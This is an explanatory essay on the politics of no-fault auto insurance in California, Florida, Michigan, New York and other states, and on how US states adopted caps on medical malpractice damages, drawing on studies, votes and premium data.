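In 1986, California trial lawyers spent $5 million opposing Proposition 51, which limited how much a partly responsible defendant could have to pay for a victim's pain and suffering, and lost badly. The following year they made a truce with insurers, doctors and business groups. A state senator, Bill Lockyer, wrote the terms on a napkin at a Sacramento restaurant. For five years, the parties would consult one another before pushing for new laws on 11 subjects, including no-fault.

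Nobody had invited the consumer groups. Within weeks, Harvey Rosenfield, an organiser trained by Nader, announced a ballot measure to regulate insurers and cut premiums by 20%. The insurers countered with their own measure, Proposition 104, and by November 1988 voters had five measures to choose from.

| Proposition | Main backer | What it offered | Budget | Vote in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
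| 100 | Trial lawyers | Rate regulation and a ban on limits to lawyers' fees | $16 million | 40.9% |
| 101 | One insurance company | Lower injury premiums and limits on pain-and-suffering awards | $5.5 million | 13.3% |
| 103 | Rosenfield and Nader | Rate regulation and a 20% cut in rates | $3 million | 51.1% |
| 104 | Insurance industry | No-fault | $55 million | 25.5% |
| 106 | Insurance industry | Limits on lawyers' contingency fees | $3.6 million | 46.9% |

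Proposition 104 would have allowed suits for pain and suffering only after a "serious and permanent" injury, which would have been the strictest rule in the country. It would have required only $10,000 of coverage for medical bills and $15,000 for lost wages. The measure ran to more than 100 pages and included clauses to protect insurers from regulation and from competition by banks, and opponents called it a Trojan horse.

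The insurers started advertising in February. In May, before the trial lawyers had run most of their own advertisements, their private polling found support for no-fault only slightly above 50%. The lawyers' first commercial showed a man walking through a junkyard and asking since when it was a good idea for a bad driver to no longer be responsible. Later ones attacked the insurers, which was easy because 45% of respondents in a June poll blamed insurers for the cost of insurance, while 36% blamed lawyers and the legal system. By election day, support for no-fault had roughly halved.

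The lawyers' campaign probably contributed to the defeat of Proposition 104, but the other results suggest that many voters were already inclined to oppose it. Rosenfield's measure passed on a budget of $3 million, so money didn't decide the election. Distrust of insurers can't fully explain the result either, because the same industry's attempt to limit lawyers' fees got 46.9% of the vote, 21 points more than Proposition 104. Some of that gap may have come from the unrelated clauses in Proposition 104, so the vote was not a clean test of no-fault.

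### The bill that kept losing by one vote

The next attempt removed those clauses. Patrick Johnston, the Democrat who chaired the Assembly's insurance committee, worked with Consumers Union (the publisher of *Consumer Reports*) and two groups that represented poor and minority Californians. Many of the two groups' members drove uninsured because they could not afford the coverage the law required. In Inglewood, near Los Angeles, a minimum policy cost a 25-year-old with a clean record $1,400 a year.

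The groups proposed a basic no-fault policy for $160, and actuaries at the state insurance department thought it could break even without a subsidy. The groups had concluded that the right to sue was worth little to their members. About half of the people in crashes were at fault and so could not collect, and others had no other driver to sue. Insurers, Republicans and several civil rights organisations joined the groups in supporting the proposal.

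Willie Brown, the Democratic speaker of the Assembly, opposed Johnston's no-fault bill. He had a rival bill that promised cheap insurance without no-fault, and in June 1989 he persuaded a committee to merge Johnston's bill into his own. The Senate then removed the no-fault parts. In January 1990 Johnston's bill came back and fell one vote short in committee, after two of its co-authors abstained.

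Johnston moved to the Senate and tried again in 1991, with the support of a new Republican governor. Insurers spent more than $1 million on a public campaign, and one senator received over 1,000 calls and letters. But the bill had to pass a committee chaired by Lockyer, who had become a part-time lawyer at a personal injury firm. It needed six votes and got five, with five against and one abstention.

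The trial lawyers' donations mattered. The lawyers gave $873,246 in the 1988 primary season, nearly all of it to Democrats. But insurers gave more in total, and after the lawyers stopped donating to Johnston, insurers replaced the money. Burke thinks the lawyers also had an advantage because Democratic leaders shared their outlook and saw them as defenders of the underdog. Brown's alternative helped them too, because it let legislators vote for cheaper insurance without voting against the lawyers.

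Party mattered much more than profession in these votes. Across three committee votes on the bill, Republicans supported it 18 times out of 20 and Democrats nine times out of 34. Among Democrats, lawyers were only slightly less supportive than others. But *The Role of Lawyer-Legislators in Shaping the Law* (Matter and Stutzer, 2015), a larger study covering 64 state and federal votes on tort reform from 1995 to 2014, found that lawyers were less likely to support limits on lawsuits, even after accounting for ideology. That is better evidence than Burke's 20 House votes, which showed almost no difference, though it doesn't establish whether lawyers vote to protect their profession or because they believe in courts.

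### Silicon Valley pays for a rematch

In March 1996 Californians voted on Proposition 200, a much purer no-fault plan that would have abolished nearly all injury suits between motorists while leaving private insurers in charge. Its originator, the columnist Andrew Tobias, got money from Silicon Valley companies by tying it to two other measures. Technology firms particularly wanted the first, which limited shareholder suits after a fall in a company's share price. The second limited lawyers' contingency fees.

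The lawyers used the companies' funding against the campaign. Their advertisements portrayed the companies as wolves, and one turned a technology executive's face into that of Charles Keating, a banker convicted in the savings-and-loan scandal. The insurance industry mostly stayed away after its defeat in 1988, though Sugarman reports that some insurers gave lukewarm support. That left the campaign with less money than its opponents. Even Consumers Union, which had helped write Johnston's bill, opposed this measure as too extreme. The measure lost by 65% to 35%.

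Voters also had reason to be unsure whether no-fault would save them money. In a RAND paper, *The Effects of a Proposed No-Fault Plan*, Carroll and Abrahamse (1996) estimated that a pure no-fault plan for California would cut the cost of compensating injuries by 21% to 54% and premiums by 11% to 29%. Opponents predicted increases of up to 40%. Consumer Watchdog, Rosenfield's organisation, objected that RAND's savings would go to insurers rather than policyholders. The objection is partly fair, because lower costs reach motorists only if competition or regulators force premiums down. But it was weaker in California, where Rosenfield's own Proposition 103 had given the state power over insurance rates.

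Eight months later, 76% of California voters approved Proposition 213, which barred uninsured drivers from recovering damages for pain and suffering. So most voters were willing to take that right from people they thought had broken the rules, but not from careful drivers under a scheme that also paid careless ones. This supports the idea that voters cared about blame, and it is hard to explain with the lawyers' spending alone.

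### Arizona and Hawaii

O'Connell believed a voluntary plan would be easier to pass. But Arizona voters rejected a choice measure by a wide margin in 1990, even though it would have let them keep their existing rights. Sugarman says the lawyers outmatched the measure's supporters in the campaign.

Hawaii already had a limited no-fault law when its legislature voted in 1995 to expand it into a comprehensive one. Trial lawyers, again the main opponents, lost in both chambers, but the Democratic governor, a former trial lawyer, vetoed the bill.

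Insurers had meanwhile promoted no-fault in dozens of states as an alternative to rate regulation like California's, according to Consumer Watchdog's *"Choice" No-Fault and Other Recent Proposals*. The timing probably confirmed the suspicion that insurers wanted no-fault for their own benefit.

### Why Quebec could do it

In 1977 Quebec adopted a system in which a public agency pays everyone injured in a car crash, motorists cannot sue each other over injuries, and private insurers cover only property damage. No American state has done the same. In 1998 a good driver in Quebec paid 142 Canadian dollars a year for injury cover, compared with about 100 in 1978. Prices in general had risen to 2.75 times their 1978 level, so the real cost of cover had fallen by nearly half. This somewhat overstates the savings from no-fault, because the agency collected far more than it needed in the early years,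 and by the late 1990s income from investing the surplus covered about 40% of its costs.

Sugarman's first explanation for the difference is political. A Canadian provincial government can usually pass its programme, while an American governor may face a hostile chamber or a single committee chair who disagrees. American insurers would also have fought a public monopoly. He thinks the combined opposition of lawyers, Nader and insurers may be enough to explain why no state copied Quebec.

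But Sugarman gives several other reasons, some of which would remain if the lobbies disappeared. Many Americans distrust both government and insurance companies, so it is hard to find anyone they would trust to run the scheme. They also tend to believe that people should answer for their own mistakes. That belief wins votes even though, as he points out, fault-based insurance holds drivers to account mostly in theory, because a careless driver's insurer pays and few cases reach a public trial.

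Americans would also have more to lose by adopting Quebec's rules. From 1999, Quebec was due to pay at most 175,000 Canadian dollars for pain and suffering, while an American jury could award millions. Few victims received that much, because about 17% of American drivers had no insurance and another half had coverage of $50,000 or less. Most seriously injured people would therefore have done better under Quebec's rules. The few with a rich defendant would have done much worse, and their cases were more effective in advertisements against no-fault.

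The right to sue had become more valuable since the 1960s, so giving it up for no-fault meant losing more. In 1965, most states barred victims who were even partly to blame from recovering anything. Nearly all later switched to reducing the award instead, and many observers think some legislatures did so partly to weaken demand for no-fault.

Some critics also had credible doubts about the policy itself. Early studies suggested that Quebec's no-fault scheme had caused more accidents, perhaps because drivers no longer feared being sued or because cheaper insurance put more people on the road. Marc Gaudry, one of the researchers, later reached the opposite conclusion, but the plan's reputation among American scholars had already suffered.

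These attitudes help explain why the United States differs from Quebec, but they explain less about why California differs from New York, since New Yorkers also dislike insurers and believe in personal responsibility. The process for deciding each proposal differed more. The states that adopted no-fault in the early 1970s did so through their legislatures, often before the lawyers' lobby had matured, and their laws usually still allowed many lawsuits. Supporters in California had to get a stricter plan past committees whose leaders were close to that lobby, or explain it to voters in 30-second advertisements.

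## Why did some states repeal no-fault while others kept it?

In the 1970s, 16 states passed no-fault laws that limited lawsuits. Five later repealed them, and Pennsylvania then passed a new one, which left 12, according to a 2004 memo by staff of the North Dakota Legislature. Since Colorado's law expired in 2003, the only other state to lose its law has been Florida, which went without one for a few days in 2007. High costs explain some of the repeals, but Michigan kept its law even though it had the most expensive scheme in the country.

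### Five repeals and some half-measures

| Place | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 1980 | Repealed no-fault |
| Pennsylvania | 1984 | Repealed no-fault, then let motorists choose it from 1990 |
| District of Columbia | 1986 | Let victims choose between no-fault benefits and a lawsuit after a crash |
| New Jersey | 1989 | Let motorists choose, with no-fault as the default |
| Georgia | 1991 | Repealed no-fault and ordered a 15% cut in rates |
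| Connecticut | 1994 | Repealed no-fault |
| Colorado | 2003 | Let no-fault expire |

Kentucky has offered motorists a choice since it adopted no-fault in 1974.

Consumer Watchdog, which opposes no-fault, cites several of these states as proof that repeal lowers premiums. Georgia's average liability premium fell 12.5% in the year after repeal, but the state had ordered most of that cut. Connecticut is a better example because its average premium fell 9.7% in 1994 after six straight annual increases of at least 8%.

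The group's Pennsylvania example may support the opposite conclusion. The group treats the 1990 law as a repeal, but the state had repealed its original no-fault law in 1984. The 1990 law restored limits on lawsuits for motorists who accepted them and added controls on medical costs. Pennsylvania went from the sixth most expensive state for car insurance in 1989 to the 19th in 1995.

Pennsylvania's experience also counts against Jeffrey O'Connell's prediction that most people offered a choice would take the cheaper policy. The state offered a 22% rate cut to motorists who gave up some of their right to sue, and 10% to those who kept it. About 60% kept it. They may have valued the right, or they may just not have returned the form, since anyone who did nothing kept the right to sue.

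Colorado motorists had to buy about $130,000 of no-fault benefits, though the average claim was about $7,800 and 96% of claims were under $25,000. Their premiums were among the ten highest in the country. The no-fault law was due to expire in 2003, and the governor refused to extend it without significant savings. Legislators considered a bill that would have cut no-fault premiums by as much as 30%. But North Dakota's staff reported that the most promising bills appeared to have failed after intense lobbying by trial lawyers and health care providers.

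A group that blocks every reform usually keeps the existing law. But Colorado's law had an expiry date, so blocking reform meant repeal. The lawyers could accept repeal because clients with small injuries could sue again. The providers lost an insurer that had paid for almost any treatment, so they may have assumed that legislators would eventually extend the law.

### A gap that grew from 12% to 73%

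Injury costs were 12% higher in no-fault states than in tort states in 1987 and 73% higher in 2004, according to RAND's *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, a 2010 study by James Anderson, Paul Heaton and Stephen Carroll. Lasting differences between the states, such as more crowded roads, could explain a gap but not why it grew so much.

The researchers mostly blamed medical bills. As Insurance Journal reported, they believed that people with no-fault policies used more specialised treatment, and that car insurance was more likely to pay bills that health insurance would have covered in other states. They also found some evidence that medical prices rose faster in no-fault states. If a car insurer pays a $5,000 hospital bill that a health insurer would otherwise have paid, car insurance costs more but total spending on care stays the same. The study did not measure how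 much of the cost shifted this way, so the 73% may overstate what no-fault added to the total cost of injuries.

Heaton later used a federal survey to study household spending on car insurance. His article *How Does Tort Law Affect Consumer Auto Insurance Costs?* (2015) compares changes in spending in states that altered their laws with changes elsewhere over the same period. If spending rose by $30 in a state that repealed no-fault and by $150 in the others, the estimated saving from repeal would be $120. He found that repeal cut spending by 12%, while caps on damages for pain and suffering had no measurable effect.

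This is the best estimate available, since it doesn't rely on insurers' figures and accounts for national trends. But it is based on only a few repeals, and part of the 12% is not a true saving, since it reflects households no longer having to buy cover for their own injuries.

### What happened in Colorado

Costs fell sharply after Colorado's repeal, according to figures from the Insurance Research Council, which insurers support. Insurance Journal reports that injury claim payments per insured vehicle ranged from $209 to $226 from 1996 to 1999, rose to $306 in 2002 and fell to $223 in 2004. Colorado's average liability premium fell from $559 to $476 between 2002 and 2004, while the national average rose more than 9%.

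Supporters of no-fault replied that drivers were paying less because they had less cover. The old law had guaranteed $50,000 of medical cover. After repeal, only about 32% of vehicle owners had any optional medical cover, most commonly $5,000, according to the Florida Senate's *The Effect of Repealing the Florida Motor Vehicle No-Fault Law* (2007). Rates for liability cover, which pays for injuries to other people, rose by about half.

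The repeal moved some of the cost to health insurance, raising premiums by about 1.5%. On a $7,000 policy, roughly what one large insurer charged small employers in Florida, that would be $105, enough to cancel much of the saving on one car. Hospitals and insurers, which both had money at stake, disagreed about the hospitals' losses. The hospitals said they were losing $81 million a year. The insurers objected that the hospitals had assumed half of emergency patients were admitted, when the insurers' own research put the share at 6%.

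### How inflation brings back lawsuits

Low thresholds for suing also made no-fault expensive. Most of the original laws set the threshold at a dollar amount, such as $500 or $1,000. In *Auto Insurance Reform Options*, a paper for an insurers' trade association, Kinzler (2006) blamed trial lawyers for getting such low amounts into the laws. Inflation then reduced their real value.

Suppose a state sets a threshold of $1,000 in 1974 and medical prices rise 7% a year.

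| Year | What $1,000 buys at 1974 medical prices | Threshold needed to match the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1984 | $508 | $1,967 |
| 1994 | $258 | $3,870 |
| 2004 | $131 | $7,612 |

A course of treatment that cost $300 in 1974 would cross the threshold in 1992, even though the injury was no worse. For such injuries, the scheme would have become an add-on law without a vote in the legislature. Lawyers would only have to stop legislators from raising the threshold.

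Colorado had set its threshold at $2,500. Between 1997 and 2002, the average medical claim there rose from $4,020 to $9,033. By 2002, 45% of people receiving no-fault benefits could also claim against the other driver. Of those who did claim, 95% qualified by passing the dollar threshold.

Kinzler argued that people padded their medical bills to get past the threshold for suing. Hammitt and Rolph had found little sign of this in 1985, but by 2006 two more decades of inflation had brought far more injuries within reach of the threshold, so padding may have become more common. Rising prices would have let more people sue even without padding.

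Most of the states that kept no-fault changed their thresholds. Kinzler reported that Florida, New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania replaced dollar amounts with descriptions of serious injuries, while Kansas, Massachusetts, Hawaii, Minnesota, North Dakota and Utah raised their dollar amounts. Michigan had used a description from the start, and only Kentucky had kept its original dollar amount. This suggests that no-fault needs regular updating to survive, although legislatures that still supported no-fault were presumably also more willing to update it.

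### Doctors and clinics acquire a stake

The original fights over no-fault were mainly between insurers, lawyers and consumer advocates. Once the laws were in force, medical providers also had a large income from no-fault to defend.

Florida required each driver to carry $10,000 of no-fault coverage. Insurers had to pay any "reasonable" medical charge quickly, whoever caused the crash. Health insurers negotiate fees and limit unnecessary treatment, but car insurers had few ways to do either. Florida Senate staff cited an estimate that no-fault insurers paid about $1.36 billion a year in medical losses. Chiropractors were the most common type of provider billing for no-fault patients, and a third of claimants had an MRI in 2005.

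Hospitals said they had received $325 million from no-fault insurance in 2006. The staff thought repeal would cost hospitals less than half of that, because other insurance would pay many of the bills. A clinic that treated mostly crash victims had more to lose from repeal, and so more reason to lobby against it.

Some lawyers also came to depend on no-fault. Most of the cases that reached court were between insurers and medical providers, often over whether a treatment was necessary. When the insurer lost, it had to pay the provider's lawyer, and a judge could multiply the fee by as much as 2.5. Reformers had designed no-fault to avoid litigation, but by 2017 Florida had more than 60,000 of these lawsuits a year.

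### Did the two systems become alike?

High medical costs can't easily explain why no-fault stopped spreading. No state passed a new no-fault law between 1976 and 1987, when RAND first measured costs and found no-fault states only 12% more expensive than others.

Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, proposes in *An Alternative Explanation for No-Fault's Demise* that the fault and no-fault systems grew more alike. Under the fault system, victims who were partly to blame became able to recover something, and insurers settled routine claims by formula, with little investigation of fault. No-fault claims came to involve lawyers and disputes. Engstrom (2015), in *Exit, Adversarialism, and the Stubborn Persistence of Tort*, adds that claims have persistently moved from no-fault schemes back into the courts, and that decisions inside the schemes have become slower and more combative.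 A legislator who saw little difference between the two systems would have had less reason to fight the trial lawyers over no-fault.

RAND found some of the same convergence. Tort and no-fault states came to resemble each other in excessive claims, patterns of litigation and payments for pain and suffering. But their medical costs diverged, and repeal cut household spending by 12%, which would not have happened if the systems had become alike in every way. Engstrom's explanation therefore works better for no-fault's loss of momentum in the late 1970s, while RAND's works better for Colorado's repeal in 2003. Neither explains why Michigan, where no-fault cost even more than in Colorado, didn't repeal it.

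### Michigan cuts benefits but keeps no-fault

Michigan required every driver to buy unlimited medical coverage, which could pay for a lifetime of care after a severe injury. According to RAND's *Reducing Michigan Auto Insurance Rates*, the cost of no-fault claims per insured vehicle rose from $141 in 2000 to $277 in 2006, while injury costs nationwide stayed stable. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Medical Costs of No-fault Automobile Insurance* reports that Michigan providers charged 24% more for treating crash injuries than providers in other states did for the same amount of care.

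In 1992 and 1994, voters rejected ballot measures to limit these benefits. The legislature acted in 2019, after the businessman Dan Gilbert threatened to put his own plan on the ballot. The new law let motorists choose lower medical limits, required insurers to cut no-fault premiums until mid-2028, and capped providers' fees.

The fee limits took effect in July 2021 and were hardest on long-term home care. Providers could at first charge only 55% of their January 2019 rates for services that Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, does not price. A home-care company that used to get $30 an hour would get $16.50, and some companies stopped taking crash patients.

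In 2023, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Andary v. USAA* that the new limits did not apply to people injured before the reform. They had paid for policies that promised unlimited care, and the court held that the legislature could not take that care away afterwards. A state can therefore lower benefits for future victims much more easily than for existing ones, and the savings arrive slowly because old claims can last for decades. The reform was meant to cut the cost of no-fault, but it left the scheme in place and could not reduce the most expensive benefits already promised, which is a clear case of what Pierson calls path dependence.

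### Florida keeps failing to repeal

Florida's no-fault law also had an expiry date. In 2006 legislators voted to extend the law, but Governor Jeb Bush vetoed the bill because it lacked measures against fraud. According to Foley & Lardner, the law lapsed on October 1, 2007, and four days later legislators passed a bill to revive it. The new version let insurers cap most medical fees at twice what Medicare paid.

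Colorado let its no-fault law lapse for good, but it already required drivers to insure against injuring other people. Florida had no such requirement, so without no-fault most drivers would not have had to carry any injury cover. Senate staff estimated that 1.63 million vehicles, or 13% of the total, might go without it. Hospitals had reason to worry, since 40% of the crash patients in their emergency rooms had no health insurance.

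Car insurers and health insurers disagreed about who would pay the bills after repeal. Car insurers raised their liability rates assuming they would still bear most of the cost, while Florida's Blue Cross companies raised their own rates assuming all of it would shift to health insurance. Drivers with both kinds of policy could have paid twice for the same risk.

In later fights, trial lawyers favoured repeal and insurers opposed it, the reverse of the 1970s. Colorado's insurers had welcomed repeal because it ended their obligation to pay up to $130,000 per claim. Florida's insurers had less to gain, because the benefit there was only $10,000 and repeal would have brought more lawsuits. Insurers seem to support no-fault only when it exposes them to lower costs than the alternative.

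In 2018 the Florida House voted 88 to 15 for repeal, but a Senate committee rejected it 6 to 1. The Palm Beach Post's *‘Lying through their teeth’* (2018) reported that a study for the state had predicted an average saving of $81 per car. The insurance commissioner told senators it was reasonable to expect a 71% increase for Broward County drivers with minimum cover, who made up about 7.6% of the county's drivers. Doctors and hospitals wanted any replacement to include $5,000 of compulsory medical cover, which opponents said would wipe out the savings.

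Florida's legislature passed a repeal of no-fault in 2021, but Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it, citing "unintended consequences". Insurance Journal (2021) reports that an insurers' association had warned that the average policy could cost up to 23% more, while the bill's sponsor pointed to a state study predicting lower rates. The association had an obvious interest, and the sponsor's study dated from 2016, before the bill's terms were final.

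When repeal came up again in 2025, insurers and medical lobbyists opposed it together. DeSantis said the trial lawyers' support for the bill was a reason to be suspicious of it (Sexton, 2025). The 2025 bills died in committee and so did their successors in 2026, although drivers could read on several law firms' websites and in an AI-generated search answer that repeal had happened (Carrier Management, 2026).

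Insurers were cutting car insurance rates across Florida by August 2026, which weakens the argument that drivers need no-fault repealed to save money. *Florida tort reform delivers as carriers slash auto rates across the board* (Rosanes, 2026) attributes the cuts to three years of limits on lawsuits. When DeSantis leaves office in January 2027, supporters of no-fault will lose a governor who vetoed repeal once, but they will still have the insurers and the hospitals.

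### New York tightens its threshold

New York kept no-fault too, and in 2026 it made suing harder. Previously, a victim could claim for pain and suffering if an injury stopped her from doing most of her normal activities for at least 90 of the 180 days after the crash. A law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in late May removed that ground for suing. A driver whose back injury keeps her at home for four months and then fully heals could probably have sued before, but now she may have no claim beyond her no-fault benefits.

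The law also bars people who were mostly to blame for a crash from recovering damages. Under the old rule, someone 99% responsible could still recover 1% of her losses (National Law Review, *New York's 2026 Tort Reform*).

Trial lawyers fought the plan hard enough to hold up the state budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tort Damage Caps, Tax Break Spat Stall NY Budget* (2026). But the budget also gave Hochul an advantage. New York's legislators could not reject her plan without delaying all other spending, whereas a single committee could kill Patrick Johnston's no-fault bill in California. Hochul got nearly everything she asked for, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Hochul Signs Insurance Bill That Guts Crash Victims' Rights* (2026), which strongly opposed the changes.

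Hochul also had an ally in Citizens for Affordable Rates, a group backed by Uber. The group spent $12.7 million on lobbying between January and June, more than any other interest in the state, according to *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026). After the law passed, it ran advertisements praising Hochul, who was up for re-election.

Uber supported the repeal of no-fault in Florida in 2018, so it doesn't appear to favor either system. It wants cheaper insurance, as motorists do, and has enough at stake to pay for a campaign by itself, but it is a less reliable ally for motorists who get hurt.

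Lower costs for insurers don't guarantee lower premiums, an objection Consumer Watchdog raised in California. New York has since begun requiring insurers to get state approval before raising car insurance rates, but *New York tightened its car insurance rules* (2026) warned in December that increases filed before the change could still apply when drivers renewed their policies.

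## What does the history of medical malpractice reform show about caps on damages?

The price of doctors' liability insurance jumped in the 1970s. Most state legislatures responded by limiting malpractice lawsuits, and many capped the damages a patient could recover. Only Virginia and Florida replaced any of these lawsuits with a no-fault scheme, and both schemes cover only one kind of injury.

### Why doctors asked for caps

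A malpractice suit is a negligence claim in which the medical profession's accepted practice sets the standard of care. Burke cites research showing that only one in eight people seriously hurt by malpractice makes a claim. A no-fault scheme would invite claims from the other seven, and from patients whose doctors had made no mistake.

Figures in *The Frequency and Severity of Medical Malpractice Claims* (Danzon 1984) suggest how many more claims a no-fault scheme could bring. A study of 23 California hospitals had estimated that 17% of injuries from treatment might justify a lawsuit. Danzon's admittedly crude estimate was that at most one in ten of those led to a claim. So of 1,000 patients injured by treatment, 170 might have a case and at most 17 would bring one. A full no-fault scheme would be open to all 1,000, about 60 times as many. It could spend less on lawyers and pay each patient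 less, but those savings probably wouldn't offset the extra claims. In a two-car crash, by contrast, no-fault may add only one claimant, the driver who was to blame.

Somebody would also have to decide whether the treatment or the original illness caused the harm, which is often harder than deciding whether a crash broke a leg.

A cap avoids both problems because it adds no claimants and limits the few very large awards that insurers find hardest to predict. In one sample of claims from 1984, about 2% of the cases accounted for 62% of the money paid for pain and suffering. Danzon points out that insurers want claims to vary less but don't necessarily want them to be smaller on average, because doctors buy more insurance when they expect larger losses. Doctors do want smaller claims, so a cap offers both groups something they want.

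The American Medical Association and 31 specialty societies proposed that state medical boards decide malpractice claims instead of juries, with free lawyers for patients who could not afford their own. No state had agreed by 1993. Critics suspected the boards would listen mostly to doctors, who would be their best-organised constituents.

### Three jumps in premiums

In the mid-1970s some insurers raised malpractice rates by as much as 500% and stopped covering certain specialties. Some doctors in California and New York could not buy insurance at any price. In 1975 and 1976, 43 states passed malpractice reforms. Danzon's survey of the new laws lists 16 states that limited what a patient could recover. Other states set up panels to screen claims before trial, restricted contingency fees or shortened the time patients had to sue.

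Premiums jumped again in the mid-1980s and in 2002 and 2003, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Understanding the First Malpractice Crisis of the 21st Century* (2003). New laws followed both times. The 1980s wave was larger and reached well beyond medicine. *What Drives Tort Reform Legislation?* lists 11 states that passed their first general cap on pain-and-suffering damages in the 1980s, but only one in the 1990s and one more by 2005.

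*Politico-Economic Determinants of Tort Reforms in Medical Malpractice* (Matter and Stutzer, 2015) counts five kinds of malpractice reform between 1980 and 2008, leaving out laws too weak to matter in practice.

| Reform | What it changes | Number passed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on joint-and-several liability | A defendant who is partly to blame no longer has to pay for everyone else's share | 31 |
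| Stricter proof for punitive damages | The patient needs stronger evidence before a jury can punish the defendant | 23 |
| Caps on pain-and-suffering damages | The law sets a maximum award | 21 |
| Caps on punitive damages | The law limits or bans them | 20 |
| Changes to the collateral source rule | The jury may learn that the patient's own insurance has already paid some bills | 19 |

Some states made only small changes in the third wave. Louisiana tightened its rules on expert witnesses, and Maine stopped patients from using a doctor's expression of sympathy as evidence, according to the American College of Emergency Physicians' *Recent Reforms Enacted Since 2003*.

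### Why reformers have to hurry

Doctors can eventually pass higher premiums on to patients and health insurers, but Danzon notes that their fees adjust slowly. In 1988 New Jersey's doctor-owned insurer charged obstetricians $31,000 a year. If that premium doubled, an obstetrician who delivered 150 babies a year would have to charge $207 more per birth to cover the increase. Until health insurers agreed to pay the higher fee, she would lose $31,000 a year, about as much as each lawyer stood to lose in the earlier no-fault example. Her patients would also notice if she stopped delivering babies, which gives legislators another reason to act.

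Lower investment returns could cause the increase even without more lawsuits, because insurers invest premiums until they have to pay claims. An insurer that expects to pay $100,000 in five years must set aside $68,000 if its investments earn 8% a year, but $82,000, or 21% more, if they earn 4%.

The pressure may also ease whether or not a law passes. Danzon found that closed malpractice claims in the average state fell from 10 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 6 in 1977, with no evidence that the reforms had contributed. *The Effect of Tort Reform on Medical Malpractice Insurance Market Trends* found that in states that adopted caps late, losses and premiums had not been rising steadily just before the caps passed. It also found weak evidence that conditions were already improving.

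Reformers do best if they have a bill to cap damages ready when insurance becomes scarce. If the bill passes and premiums then level off, they can credit the cap for a recovery that might have happened anyway.

### Which states acted

Danzon tested whether states with strong medical lobbies passed more reforms in the 1970s. The number of doctors per head and the share who belonged to a medical society made little difference. States with more lawyers tended to pass fewer reforms, but the result was weak except for limits on lawyers' fees. States where one company dominated malpractice insurance also passed fewer, although under Olson's theory a dominant firm should lobby more effectively than several small ones.

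Earlier court decisions had a clearer effect. States whose judges had made it easier to sue passed more reforms, which suggests that doctors who had lost in court found legislators more sympathetic.

*What Drives Tort Reform Legislation?* covers a longer period, 1971 to 2005, and general liability laws rather than malpractice alone. The best predictor of reform was the amount of litigation, measured by insurers' liability losses, the number of tort cases and the number of lawyers. States with more lawyers reformed faster, the opposite of Danzon's result. The number of lawyers is an ambiguous measure because a state with many lawyers has both a stronger lobby against reform and more of the lawsuits that make businesses demand it.

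Matter and Stutzer also estimated that each extra percentage point of Republican seats raised the chance of a malpractice reform in a given year by 2% to 3% in relative terms. Ten extra points would raise a 10% chance to roughly 12% or 13%. They found no clear link between reform and the economic size of the health and legal sectors. They also cite research by Klick and Sharkey that found no relationship between jury awards and the passage of caps.

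The share of lawyers in a legislature had no systematic effect either. Matter and Stutzer (2015) found a gap of about seven percentage points between lawyers and other legislators in individual votes, which would change only one or two votes in a 100-seat chamber with 20 lawyers.

Texas shows how quickly a change in party control can affect malpractice reform. The Heritage Foundation's *Ten Years of Tort Reform in Texas*, which strongly favours such laws, says reform bills had failed there since 1988. When Republicans took control of the state House in 2003, Governor Rick Perry declared malpractice reform an emergency, and the legislature passed a cap on damages that year.

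### Businesses join the doctors

Doctors gained richer allies starting in the 1980s. Large companies formed the American Tort Reform Association in 1986, and the US Chamber of Commerce set up its Institute for Legal Reform in 1998. In *Civil Justice Skewed*, Gottlieb and Doroshow (2026) trace the history and finances of these groups. Both authors work for the Center for Justice & Democracy, which opposes limits on lawsuits, but many of their figures come from public filings.

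In 1995 the tobacco industry reportedly set aside nearly $5.5 million for the association, more than half of the association's budget. The association also hired a public relations firm to help create state groups called Citizens Against Lawsuit Abuse. The American Legislative Exchange Council brings companies and conservative legislators together to draft model bills for states.

The Chamber's institute spent $490.9 million on federal lobbying from 1999 to 2020, or about $22 million a year. The annual average is roughly nine times what the trial lawyers' association, now the American Association for Justice, budgeted for lobbying in 1999. The comparison excludes campaign donations, which were the lawyers' main strength, and the institute lobbied on much more than malpractice.

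These groups can't explain why the waves of reform began. The first wave came a decade before the tort reform association existed, and the association was new when 41 legislatures limited injury suits in 1986. The groups probably matter more for keeping reform on the agenda between insurance crises.

Doctors did not win a national cap, despite the money they spent. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House passed two nearly identical bills in 2003 and 2004 that would have overridden parts of state malpractice law, but neither became law, so doctors had to keep defending caps state by state.

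### What the caps did

Caps appear to reduce what insurers pay. Danzon estimated that a state whose cap took effect in January 1975 had average awards 19% lower two years later. But the effect was largest in 1976, although it should have kept growing as more cases came under the new law, so a change in attitudes may explain some of it. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Tort Reforms on Medical Malpractice* (Avraham 2007) used a database of more than 100,000 settlements from 1991 to 1998 and found that caps on pain and suffering damages reduced the number of payments each year. Matter and Stutzer's review of the research includes one study that found fewer claims and smaller payouts, especially under strict caps, but another that found no effect on the number of claims.

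Sharkey argued in *Unintended Consequences of Medical Malpractice Damages Caps* (2005) that when the law limits pain-and-suffering damages, lawyers work harder to prove financial losses. That is easier for some patients than for others. A 40-year-old surgeon who can no longer operate might claim millions in lost earnings. A retired teacher with the same injury has no earnings to lose, so most of her award would be for pain and suffering, and a lawyer may decide that her capped case isn't worth taking.

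The evidence on premiums is less favourable to caps. In the early 2000s the federal health department, HHS, argued for caps partly by comparing states with and without them, though such states differ in many other ways. In data for 1992 to 2017, insurers' costs fell substantially after states adopted caps, but premiums were higher. A 2005 study by Viscusi and Born, which Matter and Stutzer cite, also found that malpractice reforms reduced insurers' losses and raised their profits. Doctors may therefore have received less of the saving than they expected.

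Reform may attract some doctors. The Mercatus Center cites a study in the medical journal *JAMA* that found 3.3% more doctors three years after states adopted reforms that directly limited malpractice liability, or 330 more in a state with 10,000. The benefit is real but modest compared with campaigners' warnings that doctors were fleeing.

Caps may also harm patients. Zabinski and Black, in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, found that certain non-fatal safety failures in hospitals became more common in states that adopted caps. Other researchers have found little or no effect on the quality of care, so the size of any harm is uncertain.

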